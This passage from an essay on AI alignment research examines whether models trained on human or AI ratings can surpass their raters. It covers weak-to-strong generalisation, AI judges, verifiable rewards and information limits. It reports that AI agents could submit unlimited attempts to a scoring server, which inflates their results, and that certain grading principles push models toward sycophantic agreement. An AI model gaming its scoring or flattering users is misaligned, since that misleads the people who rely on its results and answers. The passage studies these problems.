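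The paper's better-known claim is that its full method matches complete human annotation with 6 to 7 per cent of the human effort. In that comparison, the researchers treated the flipped labels as the human annotations, so the standard already depended partly on a reward model.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation examines a similar problem, in which supervisors know less than the model they train. In the experiment Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a small model stands in for human raters and labels the data, and a larger model trains on those labels, including the mistakes. Researchers measure how much this training closes the performance gap between the small model and the larger model trained on correct labels. If the small model is 60 per cent accurate, and the larger model reaches 70 per cent with the small model's labels but would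 reach 80 per cent with correct ones, it has closed half the gap.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. One of the four trained the student to help its teacher by writing critiques, so that method recovered at most 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days.

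That figure is probably too optimistic, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. The results on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and combines the teacher's labels with the stronger model's own judgments. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post, it was one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap. The researchers think it failed because Sonnet 4's judgments, as they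 measured them, were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of eliciting those judgments might have worked.

Mathematics and coding have right answers that don't depend on raters. The chat data came largely from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, where the "correct" answer is the one human raters preferred. A student that closed that gap completely would have learned to match people's preferences from a poor imitation of them, but not to judge answers better than people do.

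Improvements on one dataset also transfer unevenly to others. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student models on one set of preferences and tested them on others of the same broad kind. One student scored 1.48 points above its teacher on the harmlessness data it had trained on, but only 0.52 above on a different harmlessness dataset. The researchers got better transfer by keeping the student's internal representations close to those it had before training. Even so, one student trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

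A student can surpass its teacher largely because it brings knowledge of its own. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, under simplified assumptions, that the effect requires pre-training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses one possible reason, that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first. If a pre-trained model already represents honesty in a simple way, honesty may be a simpler fit to the ratings than a long list of the raters' mistakes. But "agree with the user" is a simple pattern too, so I expect pre-training to correct scattered factual errors more reliably than it corrects a widespread preference for agreement.

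### Signals that don't come from raters' comparisons

Developers can also get information from outside the ratings through AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers. In the RLTHF experiment, training on GPT-4o's labels gave win rates of 49.2 per cent for dialogue and 59.2 per cent for summaries, not far below the rates from training on the original human labels. An AI judge avoids errors caused by boredom, but its other errors are highly correlated because it repeats them across the whole dataset.

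Researchers can give an AI judge written principles to grade by, as Huang and colleagues did when they applied the constitutional method to the public's principles. The wording of these principles can introduce the same faults as human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value, then trained a small Llama model against the judge's scores. Emphasising the values raised undeserved agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Emphasising values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it, so the problem lay in particular principles and how the researchers had specified them.

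Verifiable rewards come from checks that a program can run, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or testing whether code works. If the check measures the right thing, an unsafe answer can't win by sounding confident. But no program can check whether a refusal to lend money is kind, and in the earlier experiment, the rewards for correct answers did not encourage the model to explain itself clearly.

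OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update partly explains how one developer combines these signals. The company first trains a model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI says the relative weight of these signals shapes the result, but it doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training depends on raters' comparisons.

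The signals are also less separate than the list suggests. OpenAI said in an earlier post that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to help teach models to apply the Model Spec. People still write the principles and the tests, choose the tasks, set the weights and decide whether to release the model. The 2026 reports on Project Lily describe hundreds of contractors still rating ChatGPT's answers.

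### The limit that survives

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the claimed limit. It treats human feedback as a channel that can carry only so much information about what people value, usually because human thinking is limited. Under its assumptions, some risk of error remains however much data the developer collects. The limit is on what a model can learn from the feedback, so it needn't apply to facts that the model learned in pre-training or that a program can check.

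Later training can sometimes overcome the raters' limits, because independent mistakes average out and a model's other knowledge can correct some of the rest. But if raters share a mistake, their comparisons alone can't reveal it, and training may make it worse. To correct it, the developer needs people who don't share the mistake, a check on the facts, or a principle that rules it out, and has to give that source enough weight.

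When raters have the authority to speak for a population, it is unclear even what it would mean for a model to do better than them. A model can know more than they do about the cost of compulsory military service, but there is no reference answer for whether their country should bring it back.
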